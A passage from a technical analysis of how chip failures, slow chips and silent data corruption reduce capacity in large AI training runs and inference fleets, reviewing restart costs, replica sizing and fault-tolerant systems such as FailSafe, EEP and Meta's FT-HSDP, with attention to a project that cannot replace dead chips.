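The main reason for the disagreement is that Epoch AI's formula has no term for restarting. The analysis names recovery as a cost of failures, and gives a rough estimate of five minutes for reloading Llama 3's state, but leaves it out of the calculation. Kokolis and colleagues include it in theirs. When losses are small, their formula amounts to

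$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + g\lambda\left(\frac{t}{2} + r\right)$$

where $r$ is the restart time. The new term, $g\lambda r$, does not depend on $t$, so no choice of checkpoint interval can reduce it. A five-minute restart would add 2.7 percentage points to Llama 3's 2.1%. The restart term also grows faster with size. Doubling the number of chips raises the checkpoint loss by about 40% but doubles the restart loss, even if restarts take no longer than before. In Meta's experience they do take longer.

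The next table applies both parts to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at three failure rates, using Epoch AI's save time, the best checkpoint interval and Meta's 10-minute restart.

| Source of failure rate | Time between failures | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 50 minutes | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3 run | 30 minutes | 5% | 33% |
| Salpekar and colleagues' figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 7% | 56% |

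Restart time is the largest factor in every row. If we compare the time between failures with the restart time instead of the save time, Epoch AI's limit drops from 70 million GPUs to 300,000, which is uncomfortably close to the size of current clusters.

At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes rather than every 18, and the effective training time would be 80% rather than 44%. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The figure may come from Meta's older research clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, the larger cluster's failure rate works out to one failure every 18 minutes and the smaller one's to one every 49 minutes, though the match with the larger cluster may be a coincidence. A new cluster spread over several buildings could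 also fail more often than an established one, because it has more network equipment and more parts with early defects.

The 44% is calculated, not measured over a long run. Meta timed the restart only once at each size because the experiments were expensive, and the time some steps take varies a lot between attempts. The calculation also leaves out the work repeated after each failure. With Meta's usual half-hour between checkpoints, a run that failed every 18 minutes would often fail before its next save, so it would have to save much more often. But the calculation counts the restart as part of the 18 minutes. If failures came after 18 minutes of actual training, the share of time spent training would be 18 out of 28 minutes, or 64%.

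Both analyses can be right because they address different questions. Epoch AI shows that saving checkpoints need not limit the size of a cluster. Its broader conclusion depends on very fast restarts, with spare nodes that are already running and can copy their state directly from other GPUs, which Epoch AI acknowledges needs a lot of engineering. Meta's figures come from a system in which all 100,000 GPUs still had to stop and reconnect, and Meta still responded by changing its recovery method rather than giving up on clusters of that size.

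A small pool of spare nodes is also enough only if someone keeps replacing the nodes that fail. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would lose 20 nodes an hour, so if each takes a day to replace, the cluster needs 480 spares, less than half a percent of its size. An isolated project can return a node to the pool after resetting it or repairing it with salvaged parts, but it cannot replace one that is beyond repair.

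Stalls should become less of a problem for such a project as its cluster shrinks. With half as many chips, the job fails half as often, unless the remaining chips are wearing out. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would fail every five hours, and a 10-minute restart after each failure would take up only about 3% of the time.

### How tight groups magnify a loss

Restarting on spare nodes restores the full cluster. If there are no spares, the job has to run without the failed chip, and usually without some healthy ones too. The software normally requires every tensor-parallel group to be the same size, so one failed chip makes its whole group unusable until someone replaces the chip or rearranges the job.

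If a fraction $f$ of chips has failed at random, the share of groups of size $k$ with at least one dead chip is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 0.1% of chips are dead, 0.8% of groups of eight and 6.2% of groups of 64 contain at least one dead chip. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a cluster of 32,000 GPUs, where the failure of 0.1% of GPUs cut the usable share to 94% with groups of 64. The paper estimates that training throughput could fall by nearly 10%, equivalent to idling about 3,000 GPUs because some 32 are dead. Throughput can fall by more than the share of groups lost because the rest of a training replica can't work without the missing group. In a simulated cluster with groups of 32, dropping every replica that contained a dead GPU cut throughput by up to 12%.

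Developers accept this risk because large groups are faster when everything works. In the same team's simulations of a 32,000-GPU cluster, scale-up domains of 32 GPUs kept per-GPU performance at 87% of the reference level, compared with 68% for domains of eight. That gain justifies losing a few percent to dead chips.

How much failures disrupt training depends on how long chips stay out of service. Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days at the Llama 3 failure rate. Hardware caused 78% of the failures, and they assumed these took three or five days to fix, while software failures took three hours. More than 0.1% of GPUs were out of service 81% of the time. The simulation treats every hardware interruption as a fault that takes days to repair, which is probably too pessimistic because a reset can clear many faults.

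An isolated project cannot replace its dead chips. At the middle attrition rate of 3% a year, it would lose 0.1% of them in 12 days. After a year without any rearrangement, 86% of groups of 64 would contain at least one dead chip, compared with 22% of groups of eight. The project could still use most of its healthy chips if technicians moved working parts between racks to group the dead chips together, or if engineers switched to smaller groups and accepted slower training. But the calculation suggests that a project expecting no new supplies should be wary of designs that need every chip in a large domain to work.

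### Slow chips

A single chip can slow the entire run without failing completely. It may overheat and reduce its speed, or its network link may degrade and have to resend data. Engineers call these fail-slow or gray failures.

*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano et al., 2026) simulated the effect on 16 GPUs by cutting the link speed of one of them by 50%, 75% and 88%. Each time, communication among all 16 slowed to the speed of the weak link. In the worst case found in simulations of larger training runs, a fixed communication schedule took five times as long as one that routed data around the slow links. The paper cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and longer for those caused by hardware.

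Slow chips appear to be common. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs ran into fail-slow faults and took about 35% longer on average. It also cites a study by Lin and colleagues, in which stragglers affected 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU hours. But those delays came mostly from software dividing the work unevenly or pausing to clean up memory, which replacing chips would not have fixed.

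A dead chip eventually triggers a timeout, but a slow one may produce no error. Operators of the Solar Open cluster noticed slow nodes only when one session ran at a different speed from another. To find the slowest GPU, Meta's software looks for the one that spends the least time in communication operations. That GPU arrives last, when all the others are ready, so it hardly has to wait.

Operators then have to decide whether to keep the slow chip. Removing it means restarting the run with one fewer node, while keeping it slows every other chip. In a run on 10,000 chips, even a 1% slowdown wastes as much computing power as 100 chips provide, so removing the slow chip is almost always better, even for a project that can't get a replacement. The slow chip can still do other work, such as running a small job by itself.

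### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a faulty chip keeps working at full speed and gives wrong results. If the hardware's own checks miss the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Causes include manufacturing defects that escaped testing and ageing circuits. One chip's wrong result can enter the gradients, and the all-reduce then spreads the error to every copy of the model.

Large runs regularly encounter silent corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures, which cover only detected cases: six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

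Tyagi and colleagues tested how a permanent defect affects training. They simulated faults in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 and recorded the errors that got past its protections. They then injected such errors into one of 16 GPUs while training two small versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. They varied how often the fault occurred, when it began and which part of the calculation it affected over 7,664 complete training runs.

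Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model about as good as one trained without faults. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and a difference of up to 1% counted as normal variation. Faults that occurred in no more than 1% of steps did not measurably worsen perplexity. With a 16-bit format called FP16 and a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or higher.

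The number format also affected whether operators would notice a fault. In the smaller model, 16.7% of FP16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed perplexity. With an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. A crash is easier to deal with because operators know something is wrong and can return to a checkpoint.

Where the error occurs also matters. Faults that corrupted the weight gradients did little damage because averaging over the 16 GPUs diluted the error. Errors in the forward pass were more harmful because they spread through the rest of the calculation before any averaging.

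A model could be damaged even when its training curves looked normal. Once a fault began, the weights drifted further and further from those of the fault-free run, although the drift stayed close to zero when faults were rare. Different weights are not necessarily worse, but some faulty runs of the larger model had almost normal perplexity and still did worse than the fault-free run on two sets of language questions.

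These percentages don't measure how often corruption ruins a real training run, because Tyagi and colleagues chose the fault rates and studied only errors that had already escaped the hardware's checks. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than the ones they tested. Averaging over more GPUs should dilute some errors further, but a larger cluster is more likely to contain a defective chip.

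Restarting may not remove the damage, because a checkpoint saved after the corruption began contains the corrupted weights. Operators have to work out when the corruption started and go back to a checkpoint saved before then. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values. Engineers traced them to a server by working out which machine handled that part of the model. Such investigations took from several hours to several days.

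Meta now also tests suspect servers by running the same short training job on them repeatedly, with all randomness switched off. A healthy server produces identical checkpoints every time, so any difference points to a fault. An isolated project could run the same test without new hardware, and would have good reason to do so often as its chips aged. It would also have good reason to keep old checkpoints, since a fault might go unnoticed for weeks.

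## How does an inference fleet lose capacity when chips fail?

The simplest inference fleet has many small replicas of the same model. When a chip fails, the fleet loses the capacity of one replica, which is 1% of the total if there are 100 equal replicas.

When a replica fails, the others take over its traffic. If a fraction $f$ of the replicas is down, the load on each of the others rises by $f/(1-f)$. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated fleets of 4 to 64 replicas and took a quarter of them out of service, which raised the load on the rest by a third. At every fleet size, users waited more than four seconds for the first word of an answer, instead of about one. In the four-replica fleet, only 2.7% of the requests during the disruption had been running on the failed replica. The other requests were slower mainly because they queued behind the redirected traffic.

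Spare capacity largely determines how much users notice a failure. Cao and colleagues also ran a real fleet of eight GPUs, each serving its own copy of a model with 14 billion weights. At 8 or 9 requests per second, losing one GPU had little effect. During the disruption, users waited an average of 1.5 seconds at 10 requests per second and 26.7 seconds at 12. An operator who cannot replace the GPU can bring the wait back down by accepting fewer requests.

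The Nvidia cluster whose restarts Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted shows how little capacity small replicas lose in practice. Its 918 GPUs ran about 150 replicas, which lost 2,967 GPU-hours to recovery in 18 weeks:

$$\frac{2{,}967}{918 \times 18 \times 168} \approx 0.1\%$$

On average, 46 replicas restarted each day, and the median recovery took 3.5 minutes. If all 918 GPUs had been running one synchronous job and each restart had stopped them all for 3.5 minutes, the cluster would have lost about 11% of its time, not counting repeated work. The 0.1% excludes the spare GPUs that operators keep running to cover for failed replicas. These spares may well take up more capacity than the failures do.

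### Replicas with dozens or hundreds of chips

The replicas in that cluster had eight GPUs or fewer, but many mixture-of-experts models run on larger groups. LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026), which describes a feature of an open-source serving engine, reports that developers often spread the experts over 32 or more GPUs, an arrangement called wide expert parallelism. The extra memory lets the replica process more requests at once, which lowers the cost per token. Together, the GPUs also read the weights faster, so each token takes less time.

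Some of the largest published examples come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The best known is its 320-GPU decoding group for DeepSeek-V3. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes another DeepSeek deployment, with 32 GPUs in each prefill group and 144 in each decoding group. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) reports a smaller decoding group of 32 GPUs for Step-3, a model that runs its attention layers and experts on separate GPUs.

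Several recent deployments are smaller still. *ISER-MoE* (2026) served DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an Nvidia rack with 8 GPUs per prefill group and 16 or 32 per decoding group. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) also describes decoding set-ups of 16 and 32 GPUs, and Saereesitthipitak and colleagues ran the same model on a single eight-GPU server. In *BatchGen* (2026), the standard serving engines became unstable when DeepSeek-R1 ran on more than 16 GPUs, so the tests on up to 128 GPUs used separate groups of 16. Developers can evidently choose from a wide range of replica sizes, even for very large models.

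Separating prefill from decoding can make a small fleet more fragile. One set-up in *ISER-MoE* had five prefill groups of eight GPUs and a single decoding group of 16. If one decoding GPU failed, the 40 healthy prefill GPUs would have nowhere to send their work until the decoding group recovered or another took over.

*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons why a single failure stops a wide replica. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each GPU sends tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and waits for the results, so a dead GPU leaves the others waiting. The dead GPU may also have held the replica's only copies of its experts. The healthy GPUs run prerecorded sequences of operations, called CUDA graphs, which depend on the group still having its original members. When a GPU fails, conventional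 software restarts the entire replica.

In DeepSeek's 144-GPU decoding group, most single-GPU failures would leave the group without part of its model. Each GPU holds two of the model's 256 routed experts, so the group has 288 places, enough for one copy of every expert and 32 extra copies. At least 224 experts therefore have only one copy, and these occupy at least 112 of the GPUs.

Larger replicas also fail more often. At the Llama 3 run's rate of one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, an eight-GPU replica would fail about every eight or nine months, and a 320-GPU replica about every six and a half days. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from node uptime. If each of the 40 nodes in a 320-GPU deployment works 99.5% of the time, at least one will be down 18% of the time.

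### The arithmetic of replica size

That 18% assumes that broken nodes soon return to service. If nobody replaces dead chips, they accumulate. As with the tight groups used for training, if a fraction $f$ of all chips has died at random, the share of replicas of $k$ chips that are still intact is

$$(1-f)^k$$

At the middle attrition rate of 3% a year, a fleet would lose 1% of its chips in about four months.

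| Chips per replica | Example | Replicas intact with 1% of chips dead | Replicas intact with 3% of chips dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server | 92% | 78% |
| 16 | DeepSeek-R1 in *BatchGen* | 85% | 61% |
| 32 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, larger decoding group | 72% | 38% |
| 72 | A full Nvidia NVL72 rack | 48% | 11% |
| 144 | DeepSeek's decoding group on 18 servers | 24% | 1% |
| 320 | Original decoding group for DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | less than 0.01% |

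Nearly all of this loss comes from the position of the dead chips rather than their number. Suppose a fleet of 32,000 chips forms 100 replicas of 320. If 1% of the chips die, that is an average of about three per replica, and only about four replicas have no dead chips. But the 31,680 working chips are enough for 99 complete replicas, so the fleet keeps 99% of its capacity if the operator can regroup them freely.

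The formula also does not account for failures clustering on a few bad nodes. If all 320 dead chips belonged to one replica, the fleet would lose only that replica. The percentages in the table are therefore probably somewhat too pessimistic, even for a fleet that never regroups.

Regrouping depends partly on how the chips are connected. Chips in a replica exchange data in every layer, and the fastest links in an NVL72 rack connect only the 72 GPUs inside it. If a replica fills the rack and one GPU fails, a replacement from another rack has to connect over a slower network. Smaller replicas make regrouping easier. Two replicas of 32 GPUs, for example, leave eight of the rack's GPUs as spares on the same fast links. With 1% of chips dead, a rack has on average less than one dead GPU. The spares could form a prefill group until they are needed.

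The software matters most when there are no spare chips to complete a group. A project with 320 chips, all in one replica, cannot form another replica of that size after one fails. It needs software that can run the model on 319 chips, then 318, and so on.

### Running a model on seven GPUs instead of eight

Standard serving engines usually split a model's layers over 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. If one GPU in a server of eight dies, the engine falls back to four and leaves three healthy GPUs idle. A model too large for four GPUs can't run on that server. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can use seven, six or five GPUs instead.

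The main difficulty is splitting the attention part of each layer. Llama 3.1 70B has eight key-value heads per layer, so each of eight GPUs can take one. With seven GPUs, one has to take two, and the other six wait for it in every layer. That GPU also needs twice as much memory for its cache, which limits how many requests the whole replica can handle at once.

FailSafe gives each of the seven GPUs one head of its own and a copy of the weights for the eighth head. Each GPU calculates the eighth head for only some of the requests, so they share the extra work. The software also rotates the heads from layer to layer so that the cache fills evenly across the GPUs. A router assigns each new request to the GPU with the least work waiting.

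The system backs up the KV cache to the server's ordinary memory, which survives the loss of a GPU. After a failure, each remaining GPU loads only the weights and cache entries it lacks. Where possible, the GPUs load different pieces and exchange them over their fast links. In a test with Llama 3.1, recovery took 0.12 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for recalculating the lost cache and reloading the weights in the usual way.

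In a longer test, Xu and colleagues used one server with eight H100s to imitate eight such servers, with GPUs failing and returning according to a record of availability in Google's cloud. With FailSafe, Llama 3.1 reached 95% of the throughput that would be proportional to the number of working GPUs, and Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 92%. These were 1.28 and 1.71 times the throughput of a standard engine. Mixtral gained more because it needs at least five GPUs, so with a standard engine one failure leaves it with no usable GPUs in an eight-GPU server. FailSafe can keep it running through three failures.

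The record tracks when rented machines were available, not chip failures, so the test is better evidence about performance on odd numbers of GPUs than about failure rates. If every damaged server performed as well as the Llama 3.1 average, a fleet of eight-GPU replicas with 1% of its chips dead would keep nearly 99% of its capacity. It would keep about 96% if damaged servers fell back to four GPUs, and 92% if they stopped completely.

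### Repairing a wide replica

Wide expert parallelism needs a different kind of repair, because experts can disappear along with a chip. Sun and colleagues built a system called EEP that works in four steps:

1. Each GPU keeps a table of its partners in its own memory. If an expected signal from one of them does not arrive within a second, the GPU marks that partner as inactive and continues without it.
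2. The software works out a new arrangement in which at least one working GPU holds every expert. GPUs copy missing experts from each other where they can. If the dead GPU held the only copy, they fetch the expert from a backup in the servers' ordinary memory.
3. The software updates the tables that tell each GPU where to send its tokens. The CUDA graphs read these tables every time they run, so the healthy GPUs do not need to record new graphs.
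4. If operators can restart the failed worker, it loads its weights and records its own graphs while the others keep serving. They then add it back to the group between two passes through the model.

In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on 48 GPUs across six servers, conventional software took 348 seconds to restart after losing one worker. EEP paused for 11 seconds after the failure and for another 8 when the worker returned. Even when 16 workers failed at once, the initial recovery took no longer than about 11 seconds. With no failures, EEP's throughput stayed within 4.4% of a conventional system's.

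The failures in these tests were fairly simple, because the researchers only killed the processes running on the GPUs. EEP does not handle silent data corruption or chips that slow down without timing out. Users also have to resend requests that were in progress. The backup took up 167.5 gigabytes of ordinary memory on each of four servers. An isolated project would often have no working chip to bring back in the fourth step, but the first three steps would still let it continue with a smaller group. Each remaining GPU would have to hold more experts, which is possible only if it has enough memory.

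*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an isolated project because it assumes that a failed chip may never return. The system, developed at Huawei, removes the chip from the group, moves its requests elsewhere and rebuilds the connections among the remaining chips. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 on 80 of Huawei's Ascend chips and simulated the failure of one. Recovery took 10.2 seconds when the group had another copy of the lost weights, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart.

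Much of that speed depends on operators doing most of the compilation in advance. Compiling the model for the new number of chips takes 12.9 minutes from scratch but less than 10 seconds with this preparation. A project that kept losing chips would need to repeat the preparation for each smaller number of chips. The system also handles only one failed chip at a time, so losing a whole server would still require a restart.

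If no copy of an expert remains, ReviveMoE can reassign a chip from attention work and load the expert onto it from disk, which takes about 53 seconds in total. It can also leave the expert out and send its tokens to the next-best experts. To measure how much this harms the model, Li and colleagues removed the experts that each test used most. The average score on ten tests was 0.683 with all experts, 0.681 without 1/32 of them, 0.663 without 1/8 and 0.542 without 1/2.

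The score on a set of mathematics word problems fell much more, from 0.641 with all experts to 0.540 without an eighth of them and 0.111 without half. This was the only one of the ten tests that required the model to write out a solution, so the average may understate the damage to longer work. Running without a few experts seems reasonable for the minute it takes to reload them, but a project would have little reason to do so permanently, since it still has the weights on disk.

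### Borrowing and duplicating parts

Replicas can also share their healthy parts. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model of 8 billion weights on groups of 8 and 16 servers, each with one Nvidia A10 GPU. Each replica split the model's layers equally among four servers. When one server failed, its neighbours connected to the server in another replica that held the same layers as the failed one. This took about 30 seconds, compared with up to 10 minutes for a full restart according to an earlier study.

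The servers used ordinary 1-gigabit connections, so regrouping does not always need special links. But the model was small, and splitting it by layers requires much less communication than tensor or expert parallelism.

Qian and colleagues argue that this method limits the loss of capacity to the failed server. That is true if the borrowed server has time to spare. In a fully loaded fleet, that server becomes a bottleneck, because two replicas that share one server for a quarter of the layers can together do only the work of one. The benefit is clearer when two replicas have each lost a different server, such as one its second and the other its third. Their healthy servers can still form a complete replica, whereas without borrowing both replicas would be down.

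Tarragon, built by Zhang and colleagues, has much shorter interruptions because it keeps duplicate experts in unused GPU memory. If a GPU holding an expert does not respond, the others send the same tokens to a GPU with a duplicate. The team ran Mixtral 8x7B on 16 H200s, half for attention and half for experts. Losing one expert GPU stopped the output for about 0.3 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for a system that restarted everything. Losing an attention GPU stopped it for only about 0.4 seconds, because another server stored copies of that GPU's KV cache. Tarragon then adds a replacement GPU in the background. Without a replacement, a project would have to make new duplicates on the remaining GPUs or risk a longer stop next time.

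Widely used software has started to include features like these. vLLM (2026), an open-source serving engine, can resize an expert-parallel group without restarting the server. SGLang lists several communication options for resizable groups, including a fault-tolerant one. Anyscale, which develops the Ray software for running AI systems on many machines, offers a simpler method that removes the affected group from service and rebuilds it while other groups keep working. An isolated project might therefore only need to adapt existing tools, although the published tests cover interruptions of seconds or minutes, not years of accumulating losses.

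### Faster restarts when the hardware still works

Most failed replicas in Nvidia's cluster came back on the same GPUs, so restarting them quickly mattered more than rearranging chips. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues keep a second, idle copy of the serving software ready on the same GPUs. The copies share one set of weights in GPU memory, so the spare takes up only 4 to 8 gibibytes per GPU. On a server with eight B200s, the spare took over in less than 7 seconds, compared with 80 to 157 seconds for an ordinary restart.

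One fleet had two replicas and more traffic than one replica could handle. When a replica failed and restarted in the ordinary way, it was out of service for 148 seconds. The median wait for the first word rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. With the spare software, the replica returned in 5.8 seconds and one request failed.

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues estimate that this method would have saved 79% of the GPU-hours that their cluster lost to recovery. Since those hours were only about 0.1% of the total, the larger benefit may be that operators can keep fewer spare GPUs. The method does not help directly when a GPU is dead, because the idle software is on the same GPU. The system then has to restore a saved copy of the software on a healthy GPU and reload the weights, which is still two to five times faster than an ordinary restart.

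LUMEN reduces the disruption while a replica restarts. It spreads copies of each replica's KV caches across the others, so interrupted requests can continue there. The restarting replica first loads a small model that suggests tokens for a busy replica to check, then loads the full model in the background. In a test with eight A800 GPUs, waiting times returned to normal after 30 seconds instead of 83. LUMEN, too, assumes that the failed replica will come back.

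### What a failure costs

The most immediate loss is the work on unfinished requests. Zhang and colleagues estimate how long a request stalls if a replica restarts and generates the same answer again from the beginning:

$$T_{\text{stall}} \approx T_w + L\,t_{\text{pre}} + \left[(i-1)L + \ell\right]t_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $T_w$ is the time to restart a worker, $L$ is the number of layers, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ and $t_{\text{dec}}$ are the times per layer for prefill and for decoding one token. The failure happens at layer $\ell$ of token $i$. For Mixtral 8x7B on vLLM, a restart takes 24 seconds and each token takes about 19 milliseconds. An answer interrupted after 1,000 tokens would stall for about 43 seconds, and one interrupted after 10,000 tokens would stall for about three and a half minutes.

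Most of the repeated work is avoidable. If the router has kept the text generated so far, another replica can process all of it at once, as if it were part of the prompt. The user waits for that processing and for any queue at the new replica, but the answer does not restart from the beginning. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, interrupted requests still took 24 to 29 seconds from their original arrival to the first new word, partly because the other replicas were already busy.

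The fleet also loses capacity until the replica restarts, or permanently if a dead chip cannot be replaced. But it does not lose the model, because every intact replica has a full set of weights and a new replica can load the same weights from storage. Li and colleagues point out that inference needs no checkpoints because the weights do not change. The backup of DeepSeek-V3 in EEP was about 670 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary drive.

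A chip that silently miscalculates can spoil the answers it works on, but its errors do not build up in the stored weights as they can in training. If the weights in its memory become corrupted, operators can reload them from the stored file. An isolated project should keep several copies of that file on separate drives and check them regularly, because it could not train the model again if the last good copy were lost.

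## How far can training be made to tolerate failures?

Engineers can limit the damage from a failure by restarting faster or by reducing the number of chips that stop. Some methods only keep spare machines ready and don't change synchronous training. Others split the chips in a run into groups that rarely wait for each other. Looser coupling makes a training cluster more like a fleet of serving replicas, but the loosest methods also change the calculation that produces the model, so their developers have to show that the model is still as good.

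### Spares and checkpoints in memory

The smallest change is to keep spare machines running and hold copies of the training state in the memory of other machines instead of on disk. Google did both for its first Gemini models. When hardware failed, the job copied the state from an intact training replica. According to *Gemini* (2023), this raised the goodput of the largest job from 85% to 97%. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a similar system for GPUs that swaps reserved nodes into a running job.

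A spare chip is useful only if the network can connect it in place of the dead chip. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so a job once needed a block of adjacent working chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how optical switches removed this restriction. Each rack holds a "cube" of 64 chips, and mirrors redirect the light between racks within milliseconds, so any cube in the pod can replace any other. A pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 cubes in total, which leaves 16 as spares, or 11% of the pod.

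This flexibility matters because a job on 2,048 TPUs also depends on 512 host computers. If each host worked 99.9% of the time, all 512 would work at once only 60% of the time.

Swapping cubes is wasteful when a chip is permanently dead, because 63 healthy chips leave the job with it. At the middle attrition rate of 3% a year, an Ironwood pod would lose 16 chips in about three weeks. If they were in 16 different cubes, the pod would have no intact spares left, although the damaged cubes could still do smaller jobs. *Morphlux* (2025) proposes replacing single chips. Its design reserves four TPUs in each rack and connects them optically to a dead chip's neighbours. In simulations of 1,024 racks, this needed about a tenth as many extra chips as moving the whole job.

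Many failures can be resolved by restarting on the same hardware, without a spare. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different estimates of the share, 22.7% in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Even with in-memory checkpoints and standby processes, a restart on 64 A100s still took 35 seconds of setup and loading and 53 seconds of repeated work in Kim and colleagues' measurements. On a cluster of 131,072 GPUs that failed every 14 minutes, 88 seconds per failure would take up more than 10% of the time.

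The Leto system keeps the weights and optimizer state in GPU memory that survives a crash of the training program. A second copy of the program waits on the same GPUs, much like the idle serving software that Nvidia tested for inference. After a crash, the second copy attaches to the weights where they are and finishes the interrupted step. If a memory fault has destroyed part of the weights, Leto rebuilds them from redundant data in the server's ordinary memory.

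On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a crash every 10 minutes, training took up more than 95% of the time. The method suits an isolated project because it uses no spare hardware, but it helps only when the GPU still works, and after a permanent failure Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

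### Continuing with fewer chips

Elastic training continues with fewer chips after a failure and adds chips back when they recover. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) describes a run that did this on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over multiple datacentres. When hardware failed, the software dropped the "slice" of chips containing the fault and continued with the rest. The run lost tens of seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes when it had to wait for healthy machines. Throughput stayed at about 97% of normal until the slice returned.

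Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour, yet the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. The remaining time was split about evenly between reconfiguring the cluster after routine failures and rare cases in which the elastic system failed. Of the computed steps, 4.5% were replays or rollbacks for debugging, which leaves about 89% of the total time for new steps.

All the chips still pause at each failure, but the pauses can be short enough to waste little time. Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. At that rate, 30-second pauses would take up less than 3% of the time, compared with 56% for Meta's 10-minute restarts. Google's experience suggests that synchronous training can work on very large clusters if the software can reconfigure them quickly.

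Elastic training helps an isolated project less, because the 97% throughput is meant to last only until the slice recovers. If a chip fails permanently, its slice stays out of training until operators find a spare or rearrange the working chips, and each further failure may remove another slice.

### Groups with missing chips

Arfeen and colleagues address this waste with nonuniform tensor parallelism, which lets a damaged tensor-parallel group keep working with its remaining GPUs. If two GPUs in a group of 32 fail, the software divides each layer among the other 30. This works because the GPUs' partial results add up to the same total however the layer is divided.

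The damaged group is slower and would hold up the other replicas in synchronous training, so Arfeen and colleagues give its replica less data. In their simulations, a replica with groups of 30 GPUs processed seven samples in the time a healthy replica needed for eight, and one with groups of 28 processed six. GPUs in damaged and healthy replicas also no longer hold matching parts of the model. Before the all-reduce, each healthy group therefore moves its gradients onto 30 of its GPUs, so that every part has one counterpart in the damaged group.

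In the simulated 32,000-GPU cluster, dropping damaged replicas reduced throughput by up to 12%, and nonuniform groups cut that loss to 3%. The loss fell below 1% when the rack could also redirect power to the surviving GPUs and run them faster. For groups of 28 GPUs, this required 30% more power per GPU, and a standard rack may not be able to supply that much power or remove the extra heat.

The method also reduces the need for spares. To keep the data per step constant, the cluster needed 90 spare domains of 32 GPUs if it dropped damaged replicas, 16 with nonuniform groups, and none with extra power. These numbers assume broken GPUs return after five days.

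The results below 1% cover clusters with up to 0.4% of their GPUs dead. At 3% annual attrition, a project with no replacements would pass that level in about seven weeks. It could continue training, but the simulations do not show how much performance it would lose. Arfeen and colleagues limit the damage by packing the affected domains into as few replicas as possible. Other groups in those replicas then have to shrink to match, which frees GPUs for other work. An isolated project could use them to serve models.

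The prototype ran on only 16 GPUs, where the rearrangement slowed training by less than 1%. The job still has to restart after every failure, so nonuniform groups preserve capacity but don't prevent the time lost to restarts.

### Replicas that fail and rejoin separately

Meta's FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism) stops only the training replica that contains the failed chip. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. A failure and recovery proceed as follows:

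1. The healthy replicas notice that data has not arrived within 60 seconds and remove the failed replica from the all-reduce.
2. In each healthy replica, a lead GPU asks the others whether they have finished exchanging gradients. If all of them have, the replica applies the update. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The healthy replicas continue training. Meanwhile, the software replaces the failed GPU and restarts the 8,192 GPUs of its replica.
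4. When the restarted replica is ready, the others are about to begin, say, step 100. It copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99 directly from their memory while they train.
5. At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas send their gradients as usual and the returning replica sends a gradient of zero. All 12 receive the same total and start step 101 together.

The zero gradient solves a problem familiar from other replicated systems, in which a returning machine keeps falling behind because the others do more work while it catches up. In training, the result of a step depends only on the old weights and the sum of the gradients:

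$$w_{101} = w_{100} - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{11} + 0)$$

The returning replica has a copy of $w_{100}$ and receives the sum, so it can calculate $w_{101}$ without having processed any data.

Meta had to write its own all-reduce for this, because NCCL cannot drop a participant. In Meta's version, the server's CPU selects the participants and the GPUs move the data. It is about as fast as NCCL, and the training run was no slower than usual when nothing failed.

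Salpekar and colleagues calculate the benefit for a failure every 18 minutes. A full repair still takes 10 minutes, but all training stops for only three of them. For the other seven, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working:

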